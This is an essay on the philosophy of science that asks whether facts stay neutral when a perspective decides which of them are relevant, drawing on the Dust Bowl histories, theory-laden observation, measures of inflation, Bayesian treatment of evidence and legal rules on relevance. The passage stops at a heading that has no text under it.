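# Are facts neutral if perspective decides which of them are relevant?

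## What could it mean to call a fact neutral?

People who disagree about a war or a tax often appeal to "the facts" as common ground, assuming that facts belong to neither side and that anyone who looks at them honestly can use them to check a claim. Historians and philosophers have long questioned this. There are far more facts than anyone can mention, so people have to choose among them, and their choices seem to depend on what they want to know and what they already believe. Whether facts can still be neutral after such a choice is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge, and for the philosophy of science. It is easy to confuse with other questions: whether a statement is true, how someone has worded it, whether it bears on the claim in dispute (whether learning it should change the claim's probability), and whether the claim is worth settling.

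Two history books make a good test case. In 1979 Paul Bonnifield and Donald Worster each published a book, under nearly the same title, about the Dust Bowl, the drought and dust storms that struck the Great Plains of the United States in the 1930s. The environmental historian William Cronon (1992), in *A Place for Stories*, compared the two. Bonnifield and Worster had studied many of the same documents and agreed on most of the facts. Cronon also drew up a bare list of events in the region's history, and part of it runs roughly as follows:

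- Settlers ploughed up the prairie grass and raised wheat and corn.
- Crops sometimes failed for lack of rain.
- Some people abandoned their farms, and others stayed.
- In the 1930s there was an especially bad drought, with many dust storms.
- The drought ended, and farming continued.

Presumably neither author would deny any of this. Yet Bonnifield tells of capable, courageous people who held on through hard years and left the nation better fed. In Cronon's summary, nature made a mess and human beings cleaned it up. Worster calls the same years the darkest moment in the southern plains' twentieth century, and blames a culture that had set out to dominate and exploit the land. He includes the drought too, but as something that happens from time to time in a semiarid region. *Lecture #9*, a handout on Cronon's website, summarizes the moral contrast as human fortitude against human greed.

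The two accounts differ in emphasis, since one dwells on people staying and the other on the ploughing, and they draw different morals. They also differ about the cause, which complicates the example, because "the disaster was mainly natural" is itself a claim that could be true or false. Both the drought and the ploughing presumably contributed. Which of them someone picks out as *the* cause depends a good deal on what that person regards as normal. Someone who thinks of drought as normal on the Plains is likely to pick the ploughing, while someone who thinks of farming as normal is likely to pick the drought.

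According to the National Association of Scholars' *Dust Bowl Dust-Off*, the geographer Stanley Trimble reviewed a later edition of Worster's book and said it had many errors and a pervasive ideological bias. If Trimble is right, some of the contrast between the two books may come from mistakes. The example is therefore safer resting on the short list of events than on everything in either book.

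### Facts, true statements and accepted facts

Bertrand Russell held that the world contains facts, which stay the same "whatever we may choose to think about them". In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* quotes, the fact is the condition of the weather that makes the sentence "It is raining" true or false. A fact in this sense is something that is the case. The drought would have been a fact even if nobody had ever written about it.

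A true statement about a drought has an author and a wording, which the drought itself does not. Ordinary speech uses "fact" for both. Lander University's *Facts and Theories*, an introductory philosophy text, points out that the word is often just a paraphrase of "true statement". Philosophers also disagree about what a fact is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Facts* (2007) lists three views: a fact is a true truth-bearer (such as a proposition), a state of affairs that obtains, or a special kind of entity made up of objects having properties or standing in relations. One can discuss neutrality without settling the metaphysics, but one has to keep the senses apart, because a writer can reword a statement without changing what it describes.

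An accepted fact is a statement that people treat as true. Suppose a clerk at a weather station miscopied the year's rainfall in 1934, and every historian since has relied on the figure. The figure is an accepted fact but not a fact. When people say that the facts on some subject have changed, they often mean that the accepted facts have. The Lander University text goes further and holds that many facts depend on theories for their existence. That claim is startling when applied to droughts, but much less so when applied to accepted facts, since researchers plainly use theories to decide what to accept.

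### Perspective and values

A perspective consists of the goals, questions and background assumptions that guide how someone notices, selects and interprets facts. Two people can agree about every event on the Plains and still notice different facts. Someone who asks how communities survive a disaster will notice who stayed, while someone who asks how people should farm dry land will notice the ploughing.

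Background assumptions are what a person takes for granted when treating a fact as evidence for a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, the police find a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon. The prints look damning if one assumes that the suspect had no ordinary reason to touch it, but much less so if it was a knife the suspect used in the kitchen. The fingerprints are the same in both cases, but the assumption that connects them with guilt changes.

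Perspectives also include values. The philosopher of science Kevin Elliott, in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, finds four uses of the word in the literature: a criterion for judging theories, a causal influence on scientists' decisions, a belief about what is desirable, and the desirable thing itself, such as public health. Philosophers usually sort values by their role in inquiry. Epistemic values are standards, such as accuracy and consistency, that people use to guide inquiry towards truth. A researcher who draws a curve through scattered data points may have to choose between a simple curve and a complicated one that fits the points better, and so has to judge how much simplicity matters relative to accuracy. Contextual values are the moral, political, social and personal values that people bring to inquiry from outside. The label implies no criticism, since it covers a scientist's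 wish to protect patients as well as a drug company's wish for a favourable result.

The value-free ideal is the norm that contextual values should not influence the gathering of evidence or the acceptance of hypotheses, though epistemic values may. The value-neutrality thesis is a separate claim that scientists *can*, at least in principle, gather evidence and assess theories without making contextual value judgements. One can reject the thesis and keep the ideal, as Menon and Stegenga (2023) roughly do in *Sisyphean science*. They grant for the sake of argument that nobody can attain a value-free science, but defend pursuing it anyway, much as one might work for world peace without expecting to see it. However, Elliott reports in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that most scholars who work on the topic no longer think the ideal is tenable.

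The ideal of value-free science is narrower than its name suggests. Almost everyone accepts that interests and social needs help determine which problems scientists study and what society does with the results. People disagree about the stages in between, and even the ideal's defenders differ on which of those stages it covers. The usual definition includes gathering evidence, which is one of the points at which people select facts. Menon and Stegenga apply the ideal only to the inference from evidence to conclusion. On their version, values may affect which aspects of the evidence a researcher highlights, and two researchers with different interests may well reach different conclusions from the same evidence, but a difference in values should not lead them to *incompatible* conclusions.

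Bonnifield's and Worster's books seem to differ in some ways that are compatible and in others that are not. "Many of those who stayed showed great courage" and "reckless farming helped to bring on the storms" are different conclusions, but both could be true. "The disaster was mainly natural" and "the disaster was mainly cultural" look incompatible, at least if both writers mean the same thing by "mainly".

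### The content, the selection and the effect

Something is neutral if it does not favour a side. The word can describe what a statement says, which statements someone has selected, or how those statements affect an audience. A presentation can be neutral in one of these ways and partisan in another.

Content is neutral when a statement favors no side in what it asserts or how it is worded. "There was a bad drought in the 1930s, with many dust storms" comes close. "Greedy farmers assaulted the land" does not, because it condemns the farmers while describing them. The philosopher Hugh Lacey means neutrality of content when he lists neutrality among the components of value-free science. On this view, scientific theories make no value statements about the world. Wording can favor a side even without an obvious insult. Uekötter (2015), in *Meaning of Moving Sand*, observes that even the name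 "Dust Bowl" draws attention to the storms and away from the drought that came before them.

Selection is neutral when the choice of statements does not favour a side. A selection can favour a side even if the content of each statement is neutral. If the list of events kept only the sentences about people who stayed and farming that continued, each sentence would be as dry as before, but together they would favour Bonnifield's view. A writer could also balance the selection while loading every sentence, by giving equal space to "heroic settlers" and "greedy farmers".

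The effect on the audience is a separate question. After reading the full list in flat wording, someone who already thinks of drought as an ordinary event on the Plains may well blame the plough, while someone who thinks of farming as the natural use of such land may blame the weather. Conversely, a slanted selection may have no effect on a specialist who knows what the writer left out. A lopsided effect is not always a sign of a fault in the writing, because if the evidence favours one side, an honest presentation of it ought to move people that way.

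### The view from nowhere and the argument against neutrality

Much of the hope for neutral facts rests on the idea of a description with no viewpoint. Thomas Nagel called this the "view from nowhere", and Bernard Williams called it the "absolute conception" of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on objectivity, Nagel reaches the idea in three steps. First, people realise that things around them cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. Second, they realise that the qualities that cause these perceptions also act on other things and could exist without anyone perceiving them, so the true nature of these qualities need not resemble their appearance. Third, they try to form a conception of that true nature that doesn't depend on anyone's viewpoint. For example, a room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but it has one temperature.

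The view from nowhere is attractive because it offers the prospect of settling disputes between viewpoints by the facts alone. If two people disagree about whether a room is hot, each can appeal only to a feeling. If they ask for its temperature instead, a thermometer can settle the matter, and neither has to give way to the other's point of view. The encyclopedia entry mentions another way to end a dispute, a rule that the person of higher rank is always right, but that rule gives the loser no reason to think the answer is correct.

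Nagel did not think this detachment could cover everything. *The View from Nowhere* is about how a person can consider the world from "nowhere in particular" while still being a particular person with a personal view of it. Nagel had already argued in *The limits of objectivity* (1980) that detachment succeeds in the physical sciences but runs into trouble with conscious experience and with some reasons for action, which belong to particular points of view.

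Another difficulty is that a description from nowhere would not automatically include a ranking of the things it described. Cronon considers a pure chronicle of the Great Plains that left out nothing. A colourful sunset in September 1623 and a morning's milking on a farm in 1897 would be as prominent in it as the destruction of the bison herds. Cronon thinks such a text is impossible even to imagine, and admits that his own bare list was not one, because he included only the events he judged most important.

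From here one can construct an argument against neutral facts:

1. No one can state every fact about an event.
2. Anyone who presents the facts must therefore select some of them, and selection needs a standard of relevance.
3. That standard depends on a perspective.
4. So no presentation of facts is free of perspective.
5. So facts are not neutral.

The Lander University text illustrates step 1 with a printed page. Each letter on the page is some definite distance from a ballerina on a stage in New York, and the distance changes as she moves, so the facts about that one page have no end. Nobody who wants to explain how the page got into the book will collect these distances, and the text concludes that people need a rule for choosing facts, which is step 2. The historian Charles Beard defended step 3 in *Written History as an Act of Faith*, his 1933 presidential address to the American Historical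 Association. He said that facts "do not select themselves" and that a "frame of reference" in the historian's mind controls the selection for any large area of history. This frame includes what the historian considers necessary, possible and desirable.

Step 5 is the most disputed, and Beard's own position shows why. He thought neutral history impossible, which is close to step 4. But he also insisted that the scientific method is the only way to get accurate knowledge of historical facts, which he could hardly have said if he thought a historian's frame of reference determined those facts. Samuel Eliot Morison, a later president of the same association, spent much of his own address attacking Beard, according to the History News Network. Yet Morison conceded that historians' values enter into their selection and arrangement of facts, and held only that they must still find out "what really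 happened". The two men therefore nearly agreed on step 4.

Step 4 is about presentations and step 5 is about facts, so a defender of the argument has to connect them. The defender could say that "facts" in step 5 means accepted facts, and that perspective affects which statements people accept. Or they could make the bolder claim that observation is theory-laden, so that interpretation shapes the facts before anyone selects them.

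## How far does interpretation reach into the facts themselves?

People have to observe an event and put it into words before they can report it. If their theories and values shape what they observe and how they word it, even a single statement, such as "the sun is rising" or "prices went up by 3%", might already favour a side.

### Theory-laden observation

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, imagined a visitor entering a laboratory. The visitor sees an iron bar swinging back and forth, with a mirror on it that throws a moving spot of light onto a scale. If the visitor asks what is going on, the experimenter will say that they are measuring the electrical resistance of some spools of wire, without mentioning the bar. The visitor would have to take a course in electricity to understand what that has to do with the spot of light.

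Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), quotes this scene and calls seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking. In his own example, Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watch the dawn from a hill. Tycho believes that the sun moves around a fixed earth, and Kepler believes that the earth turns while the sun stays put. If each drew what he saw, the two drawings could be identical. But Hanson thinks that in another sense they see different things. Tycho sees the sun starting its daily trip around the earth, while Kepler sees the earth turning them both back into the light.

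Hanson thinks it is too simple to say that two observers see the same thing and then interpret it differently. He points to the familiar line drawing of a cube that seems to flip as one looks at it. When it flips, viewers do not notice themselves interpreting it. They just see a box from above, and then a box from below. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that Hanson confuses two meanings of "see", one about what reaches the eye and the other about what the viewer makes of it. Two people can see the same house in the first sense even if only one of them recognises it as a childhood home.

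Hanson and Norton agree that Tycho and Kepler receive the same light but understand it differently. This difference matters for neutrality only if it prevents observation from settling their dispute. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), gave two reasons to worry that it might, one about meaning and one about perception.

Scientists with rival theories may use the same word for different things. "Mass", for example, does not mean quite the same thing in Newton's physics as in Einstein's. If the meaning of every observation report depends on some theory, then no report can provide a neutral test between theories.

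One worry is that a theory changes the perceptual experience itself. Kuhn relied partly on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes. They briefly showed people playing cards, including anomalous ones such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing ordinary cards, such as a red four of hearts, and needed repeated exposures before they said that something looked wrong, but they eventually described the cards correctly. Brewer and Lambert reviewed the psychology and the history of science and concluded that theory strongly influences perception only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or when the perceptual judgement is difficult. Those conditions hold when people glimpse a card, but not when they get a good look at it.

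In 1875 Arthur Worthington began studying how drops of liquid break up when they hit a hard surface. He used flashes of light to see the splashes, then drew what he had seen. The drawings showed beautifully symmetrical splashes. When he turned to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find irregular splats. He went back to the old drawings and found that he had recorded some irregular splashes at the time but had dismissed them as accidents. His belief in symmetry had clearly affected what he thought he was seeing, but he had still drawn some irregular splashes, and the photographs showed them whatever he believed.

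### What rivals can still agree on

Joseph Priestley thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and did not believe that oxygen existed. Antoine Lavoisier thought that burning things combined with oxygen. To test an unknown gas, Priestley ran some of it into a graduated tube over water, added what we now call nitric oxide, and measured how far the water level changed. He took the change as a measure of phlogiston, and Lavoisier, after giving up on phlogiston, took it as a sign of oxygen, but they reported the same water levels.

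Norton calls this "winding back". When two theories compete, people can retrace the steps between the event and the report until they reach a description that uses the terms of neither theory. In the 1920s the physicist Dayton Miller announced that he had detected the "ether drift", a current of the invisible medium that many physicists had once thought carried light. The phrase presupposed an ether, which Einstein's special theory of relativity did not need. But both camps could restate the claim by saying that a pattern of light and dark bands shifted with the earth's daily rotation. They also agreed that such a shift, if real, would count against Einstein's theory. Einstein suspected that uneven temperatures had produced it. Tycho and Kepler could wind back too, by saying that the gap between the sun and the horizon is growing.

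The theory behind an experiment often doesn't guarantee what the readings will be. If it did, agreement on the readings would be worth little. Albert Michelson, who built the kind of instrument that Miller used, wanted to measure how fast the earth moves through the ether. He designed his experiment on the assumption that the ether existed, but the effect he expected did not appear. Physicists later counted the result as evidence against the ether.

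Winding back deals mainly with the worry about meaning, but there are other ways to check perception. Assistants in one laboratory kept reporting faint flashes on a screen, supposedly from particles striking it, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in a similar experiment. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited the laboratory and, without telling the assistants, switched the equipment between its normal setting and one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at almost the same rate either way, and both sides agreed to discard the data.

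Kuhn could reply that none of these descriptions is free of theory, and Norton concedes as much. "The water rose to this mark" presupposes much about water and glass tubes. But neither Priestley nor Lavoisier doubted any of that, and a dispute between two theories requires only a description that is neutral between those two. This neutrality is far more modest than the view from nowhere, and it isn't always available, since people may have lost the records they would need to recover such a description. Still, even if all observation is theory-laden, it doesn't seem to follow that observation always favors one side of a dispute.

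### Words that describe and judge at once

People who argue about a government or a schoolteacher rarely have a measurement like a water level to appeal to, and much of their vocabulary is evaluative. Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), considers the word "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher without needing to add that cruelty is bad. But a historian who writes that a monarch was exceptionally cruel, or that the regime's cruelties provoked rebellions, can be describing what happened. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", "brave" and "rude", thick concepts. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate a thing without describing it in much detail.

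Putnam argues that "cruel" can't be split into a description, such as "causing deep suffering", and a disapproval that a careful writer can leave out, because nobody can state the descriptive half correctly. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain without usually being cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a talented young person into dissipation, and so ruins their talent, may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. A speaker has to be able to take up the point of view from which cruelty is bad, at least in imagination, to know which new cases the word covers.

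The philosopher John Dupré makes a similar case about science in *Fact and Value* (2007). He compares "The United States is a violent country" with "Sam is a violent little boy". A sociologist could turn the first sentence into a claim about murder rates, but most parents would take the second as a criticism, probably of themselves. A psychologist could define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, and then insist that the remark about Sam is purely factual. Dupré replies that people only draw up such a scale because they want to know which children have a problem. Precise criteria for a top-grade potato, or for murder, have the same kind of purpose.

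Dupré suggests that if physics is free of values, this is because most of it doesn't matter to us. On this view, "Electrons have negative charge" is neutral because, curiosity aside, nobody has a stake in it. This seems too strong, because a fact can be important even when it is stated without evaluation. "The river has risen two metres" may matter enormously to a town, but the sentence contains no praise or blame. Dupré does show that plain wording has a drawback. A politician who hears that a country is violent has a reason to act, while one who hears that it scored 84 on some index has to ask whether that is high and whether it is bad.

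### One year, four rates of inflation

Even numbers depend on someone's decision about what to count. According to *Value-Free Science?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dupré objects that economists measure inflation by putting the prices of luxuries and basic necessities on the same scale, and so ignore how differently these prices affect people.

To measure inflation, a statistician chooses a basket of goods and weights each price change by that item's share of spending. Suppose, with made-up figures, that in one year food prices rise by 10%, rents rise by 6%, and the prices of luxuries fall by 5%. A poor household spends half its money on food, 40% on rent and 10% on luxuries. Its rate of inflation is

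0.50 × 10 + 0.40 × 6 + 0.10 × (−5) = 6.9%.

A rich household with different habits gets a different answer from the same prices. Suppose also that the rich household spends four times as much in total as the poor one. Then there are at least two ways to combine them:

| Basket | Food | Rent | Luxuries | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor household | 50% | 40% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Rich household | 15% | 25% | 60% | 0% |
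| All spending pooled | 22% | 28% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Each household counted equally | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% | 3.45% |

The pooled figure is close to the rich household's because most of the money in the pool is theirs. The first row is useful for working out how much a poor pensioner's income must rise to keep up with prices, and the third for measuring how the cost of everything people bought changed. Arithmetic can't show which purpose to choose, and a government that raises pensions by 1.4% has made a choice that leaves some people better off and others worse off.

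Yet each of the four figures is correct. Once the statistician has fixed the basket and the method, the prices determine the result. A finance minister who wants to save money on pensions cannot make 1.4% the right figure for the poor household's basket. The figures don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. They seem to conflict only when people argue about whether "inflation" was high without specifying the basket and method, much as Bonnifield and Worster seem to conflict over *the* cause of the Dust Bowl.

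### Characterising and appraising

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel) proposed a distinction that fits this result well. A characterising value judgement estimates how far something has a more or less clearly defined property, while an appraising value judgement approves or disapproves of it. In Nagel's example, a physiologist who examines an animal's blood may need some judgement to decide whether the animal is anaemic, since the boundary isn't perfectly sharp, but can decide this without judging that anaemia is bad. Nagel admitted that social scientists often mix the two kinds of judgement, but thought that with enough care they could separate them.

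The psychologist's scale for violent children passes Nagel's test, because one can count acts of aggression without disapproving of them, even if disapproval is the reason the scale exists. "Cruel" is a harder case. If Putnam is right, a historian can't use a purely descriptive checklist to work out which of a king's acts were cruel.

Even so, I think Putnam's argument weakens Nagel's distinction less than it may seem to, because people can imagine a point of view without sharing it. A historian of religion can learn which acts a devout community would have called blasphemous, and apply the word just as its members did, without thinking blasphemy is wrong. Similarly, someone could judge correctly that an act was cruel and feel no disapproval at all. Nagel's distinction therefore seems to hold for the two judgements, but it doesn't provide a value-free definition of "cruel", and readers may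 still hear disapproval in the word. A historian who wants neutral content would do better to write that the king had the prisoners blinded. The king's admirers and critics can both accept that sentence, though readers must work out for themselves what they would have learned from the word "cruel".

### Only interpretations?

Friedrich Nietzsche's remark that there are no facts, only interpretations, is the most famous statement of the view that no fact is free of interpretation. He wrote it in a notebook of 1886–87 and never published it. It became well known through *The Will to Power*, a collection that editors put together from his notes. He was replying to positivism, which he describes as stopping at phenomena and saying that there are only facts. His target is the fact "in itself", a bare datum that needs no interpreter. He also criticizes the opposite view. Someone who says that everything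 is subjective is also interpreting, he writes, because the "subject" is something that people have added. The note is therefore poor support for the idea that everyone has their own truth. Read as an attack on the idea of uninterpreted data, it is close to what Hanson said about seeing.

Many people read the slogan more strongly, as a form of factual relativism, the view that what is a fact depends on the perspective of the person judging it. The standard objection is that this reading refutes itself. If it is a fact that there are only interpretations, there is at least one fact, and the slogan is false. If it isn't a fact, the slogan is just one more interpretation, and people with a different one have no reason to give theirs up. Relativists tend to exempt their own thesis from their relativism, a mistake the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum called the "self-excepting fallacy."

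A relativist can accept the second option without contradiction. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche imagines a reader objecting that his own account of nature is only an interpretation too, and answers, "so much the better". This keeps the view consistent but makes it weak, since it no longer gives anyone who believes in facts a reason to stop. Using theory-laden observation as evidence for the strong reading is also a problem, because the playing-card experiment can't show that expectations mislead people unless the card really was a black four of hearts.

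In her 1967 essay "Truth and Politics", Hannah Arendt accepts nearly all of the argument from selection but denies that it counts against the existence of facts. She holds that each generation may rearrange the facts to suit its own perspective but has no right to alter them. She illustrates this with a story about Georges Clemenceau, who had led France at the end of the First World War. In the 1920s a German representative asked him what future historians would say about who was to blame for the war. Clemenceau said he didn't know, but they would certainly not say that Belgium invaded Germany.

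"Invaded" is not a perfectly neutral word, and a defender of Germany might have preferred to say that its army "passed through" Belgium. But both sides can agree that German troops crossed the Belgian frontier on 4 August 1914. Softer wording can make the event sound less serious, but it can't turn it into a Belgian attack. Arendt did fear that a powerful enough government could remove such an event from every record. The troops would still have crossed the frontier, but their crossing would no longer be an accepted fact.

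The influence of theories and interests on observation and wording is therefore not enough to show that facts aren't neutral. People always observe with some theory and describe with some interests, but those who disagree can often find a description that favours none of them, and its truth does not depend on their hopes. Selection is a separate problem because people who agree about every description can still disagree about which facts are relevant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people use theories to decide which observations to make, as well as to describe the results. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would record the weight of the stone, the height it was raised to and the time it took to come to rest, while Galileo would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Each could confirm the other's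 figures and still see no reason to record them.

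## What makes a fact bear on a claim?

An Aristotelian might ignore the length of Galileo's pendulum for either of two reasons. The length may not seem to affect how a heavy body comes to rest, which is what the Aristotelian wants to understand. In that case, the length has no *bearing* on the claim in question. Or the length may plainly affect how long a swing takes, but the Aristotelian doesn't care about that. In that case, it bears on a claim that isn't *material*, meaning that settling the claim doesn't matter to the question at hand. A relevant fact needs both bearing and materiality, and a person's goals affect the two in different ways.

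### Bearing as a change in probability

Let H be a claim, E a report of some fact, and K the background assumptions. P(H | K) is the probability of H given K alone, and P(H | E and K) is its probability given both E and K. E bears on H, given K, if

P(H | E and K) ≠ P(H | K).

E supports H if the number on the left is higher and counts against H if it is lower. If the two numbers are equal, E has no bearing on H for anyone who assumes K.

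The definition goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The philosopher George Bowles, who criticises it, calls it the "received" definition. In one of Keynes's examples, someone draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls. Ordinarily a ball's colour has no bearing on whether it will be drawn. But if the black balls are iron, the white balls are tin, and the person is using a magnet, the colour matters a great deal. The colours are the same in both cases, and only K has changed.

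Keynes noticed that a report as a whole can have no bearing on a claim even though parts of it have some. Suppose a police report says that one witness saw the suspect near the crime and that another, equally reliable, saw the suspect in a different town at the time. The two statements might cancel out and leave the probability of guilt unchanged. Keynes therefore preferred a stricter definition, on which a report is irrelevant only if nothing new that follows from it would change the probability.

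Keynes thought that people sometimes have to recognise directly that one statement makes another probable, much as they recognise that a conclusion follows from its premises. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted rules for judging this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap held that a framework, meaning a language together with its rules of inference, can fix how strongly E confirms H. Within such a framework, "E makes H 80% probable" is true or false by logic alone, regardless of what anyone hopes.

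However, someone still has to choose the framework. Suppose there are four ravens, each either black or not, which makes 16 possible arrangements. The first three turn out to be black. If all 16 arrangements were equally likely to begin with, the fourth raven is still 50% likely to be black, so the first three have no bearing on it. But if each possible *number* of black ravens, from none to four, was equally likely, then "all four are black" started with a probability of 1/5. "The first three are black and the fourth isn't" started with only 1/20, because it is one of four ways to have exactly three black ravens. The fourth raven is now 80% likely to be black.

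Carnap preferred the second method because the first would make it impossible to learn from experience. This is a good reason, but nobody could have learned it from the three ravens alone. K therefore has to include assumptions about how far the cases people have seen are a guide to those they haven't, as well as ordinary facts about magnets and tin.

### The missing parallax

If the earth travels around the sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly against more distant ones over a year, as a fence post seems to shift against the hills behind it when someone walks past. This shift is called stellar parallax, and for centuries astronomers looked for it without success. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson discusses this case when presenting an argument by Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, about how evidence depends on assumptions.

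Let H be "the earth moves" and E be "astronomers see no parallax". The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that H starts with a probability of 0.5. If the earth stands still, E is certain. If the earth moves and the stars are fairly near, astronomers would probably see the shift, so give E a probability of only 0.05. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | E and K) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.525 ≈ 0.05.

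The missing parallax is strong evidence against a moving earth. Now change K, and suppose that the stars are so far away that nobody could see the shift even if the earth moved. E is then certain either way, and the same calculation gives

P(H | E and K) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The astronomers' report now has no bearing on whether the earth moves.

The direction of the change doesn't depend on starting at 0.5. If the stars are near, someone who begins 90% confident that the earth moves should end up at about 31%, and someone who begins at 10% should end up below 1%. They still disagree, but both should become less confident, because the missing parallax is twenty times as likely on a still earth as on a moving one. Wanting the earth to move can't turn E into support for H. It could affect the result only by changing the starting probability or the assumption about the stars.

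People needn't be certain of their assumptions, either. Someone who thinks the stars are equally likely to be near or far, whether or not the earth moves, should lower the probability of a moving earth from 0.5 to about 0.34. Someone already sure that the earth moves should instead respond to the same report by raising the probability of distant stars from 0.5 to about 0.95.

### Are background assumptions value judgements?

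Longino argues in *Evidence and Hypothesis* (1979) that the same state of affairs can be evidence for conflicting hypotheses if people bring different background beliefs to it. One of her examples is the discovery of oxygen, where Priestley and Lavoisier agreed on the water levels but disagreed about what the levels were evidence for.

Longino was arguing against positivists such as Carl Hempel and Carnap. The philosopher K. Brad Wray explains that she took them to believe that the form of a hypothesis determines what counts as evidence for it. This is plausible for "all ravens are black", since "this raven is black" is an instance of it, though the four ravens suggest that form isn't enough even there. But "the earth stands still" isn't a generalisation about what astronomers see through their instruments. Most interesting hypotheses describe processes that nobody observes directly, so something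 has to connect them with the data.

In Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, background assumptions connect facts to claims. Suppose researchers find that animals with more of some hormone also behave in a certain way. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour if one assumes that hormones generally regulate the processes in which they occur. If hormones might just as well be effects of those processes, the correlation supports the causal claim much less. Researchers often take such assumptions for granted without stating them. Longino calls them "the vehicles by which social values can enter into scientific judgment", and argues that no mechanical procedure can guarantee the removal of these values because none can remove all the assumptions.

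"The stars are near" is not a value judgement, though someone might believe it because of one. Tycho Brahe, for example, found the idea of an enormous and apparently purposeless gap between the planets and the stars absurd. If that was the only reason to think the stars were near, then a view about what the universe ought to be like affected what the missing parallax seemed to show. But the actual distance to the stars doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of empty space. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel published a convincing measurement of one star's parallax. It was about a third of an arcsecond, roughly two hundred times smaller than the angles Brahe could measure, so Brahe could not have seen it.

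Tests of an assumption depend on assumptions too. Brahe also had a better argument. Bright stars seem to have a visible width, and if they were as far away as a moving earth required, some would have to be about as wide as the earth's whole orbit. This was a reasonable objection until astronomers realised that the apparent width is mostly an effect of how light spreads out in the eye and the telescope. So the evidence about distance depended on an assumption about optics, which people could test in turn. No test is free of assumptions, but people who disagree about distance may well agree about optics and can start from there.

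John Norton goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that facts, rather than value judgements, justify inferences from evidence, although the entry expresses doubt that they can do so without any help from values. The parallax case suggests that Norton and Longino may partly be answering different questions. If the stars are far away, then inferring a still earth from the missing parallax is a bad inference no matter who makes it or why, which supports Norton. But astronomers before Bessel did not know the true distance, so they had to rely on what they accepted about it, and their values could influence that, as Longino says.

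Some assumptions are also harder to test than others. In the hormone example, researchers can test whether the hormone changes the animals' behaviour by giving it to some and not to others. But if they describe the behaviour as "aggressive", they have to choose a scale for aggression, like the psychologist studying violent children, and they can't settle that choice by experiment.

Longino doesn't conclude that all assumptions are equally acceptable. She thinks they should face criticism from people with a variety of perspectives, because those who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. A research community can be very good at catching the odd beliefs of individual members and still miss the beliefs they all share. She adds that people needn't abandon an assumption just because a critic shows it lacks firm support, but they should give up any excessive confidence in it. In the parallax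 example, an astronomer who had taken for granted that the stars were near, then admitted they were just as likely to be far away, would go from 0.05 to 0.34.

### Why a court asks two questions

Lawyers have to distinguish bearing from materiality because trial time is limited. The U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), which applies in American federal courts, requires that evidence have "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable", which is bearing, and that the fact be "of consequence in determining the action", which is materiality. "Fact" here really means a claim in dispute.

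The advisory committee that drafted the federal rules wrote that relevancy "exists only as a relation" between a piece of evidence and something a party may try to prove, and isn't inherent in the evidence. Its example is a defendant who bought a revolver shortly before a fatal shooting. The committee explained that deciding how much this purchase helps to prove the charge takes analysis and reasoning. In the terms used above, it depends on K. The purchase counts against the defendant if few people in the area buy revolvers, but matters much less if the victim was killed with a rifle.

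The second condition depends on what the case is about. According to a comment on Minnesota's similar rule, published by the Minnesota Legislature, what is "of consequence" depends on the claims the parties have made, the legal ground on which they seek compensation, and the law that applies. A slight effect on the probability is enough to meet the first condition, but even a large effect doesn't make up for failing the second.

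Suppose a tiger escapes from a private zoo and injures a neighbour, who sues. A witness testifies that the owner checked the lock every night, which makes it more probable that the owner was careful. But if the law makes owners of wild animals pay for any injury, no matter how careful they were, the owner's care doesn't affect whether they must pay, and the testimony is irrelevant on that point. If the legislature changes the law so that only careless owners have to pay, the same testimony may decide the case.

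Changing the law in this way doesn't affect how probable the testimony makes it that the owner was careful, only whether the court needs to know. The legislature presumably chose between the two laws by making a value judgment about how to balance the safety of neighbours against fairness to owners. So goals and values can properly determine which claims are material, but once someone has specified the claim and the background assumptions, including any about probability, how the evidence bears on the claim is no longer up to them.

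Goals can still indirectly influence a fact's bearing on a claim. The owner's lawyer would like the jury to assume that the witness is honest, and the neighbour's lawyer would like the opposite. But the witness's honesty is a separate claim, and each lawyer has to argue for or against it, not just say that the assumption would suit their client.

### Which kidney operation works better?

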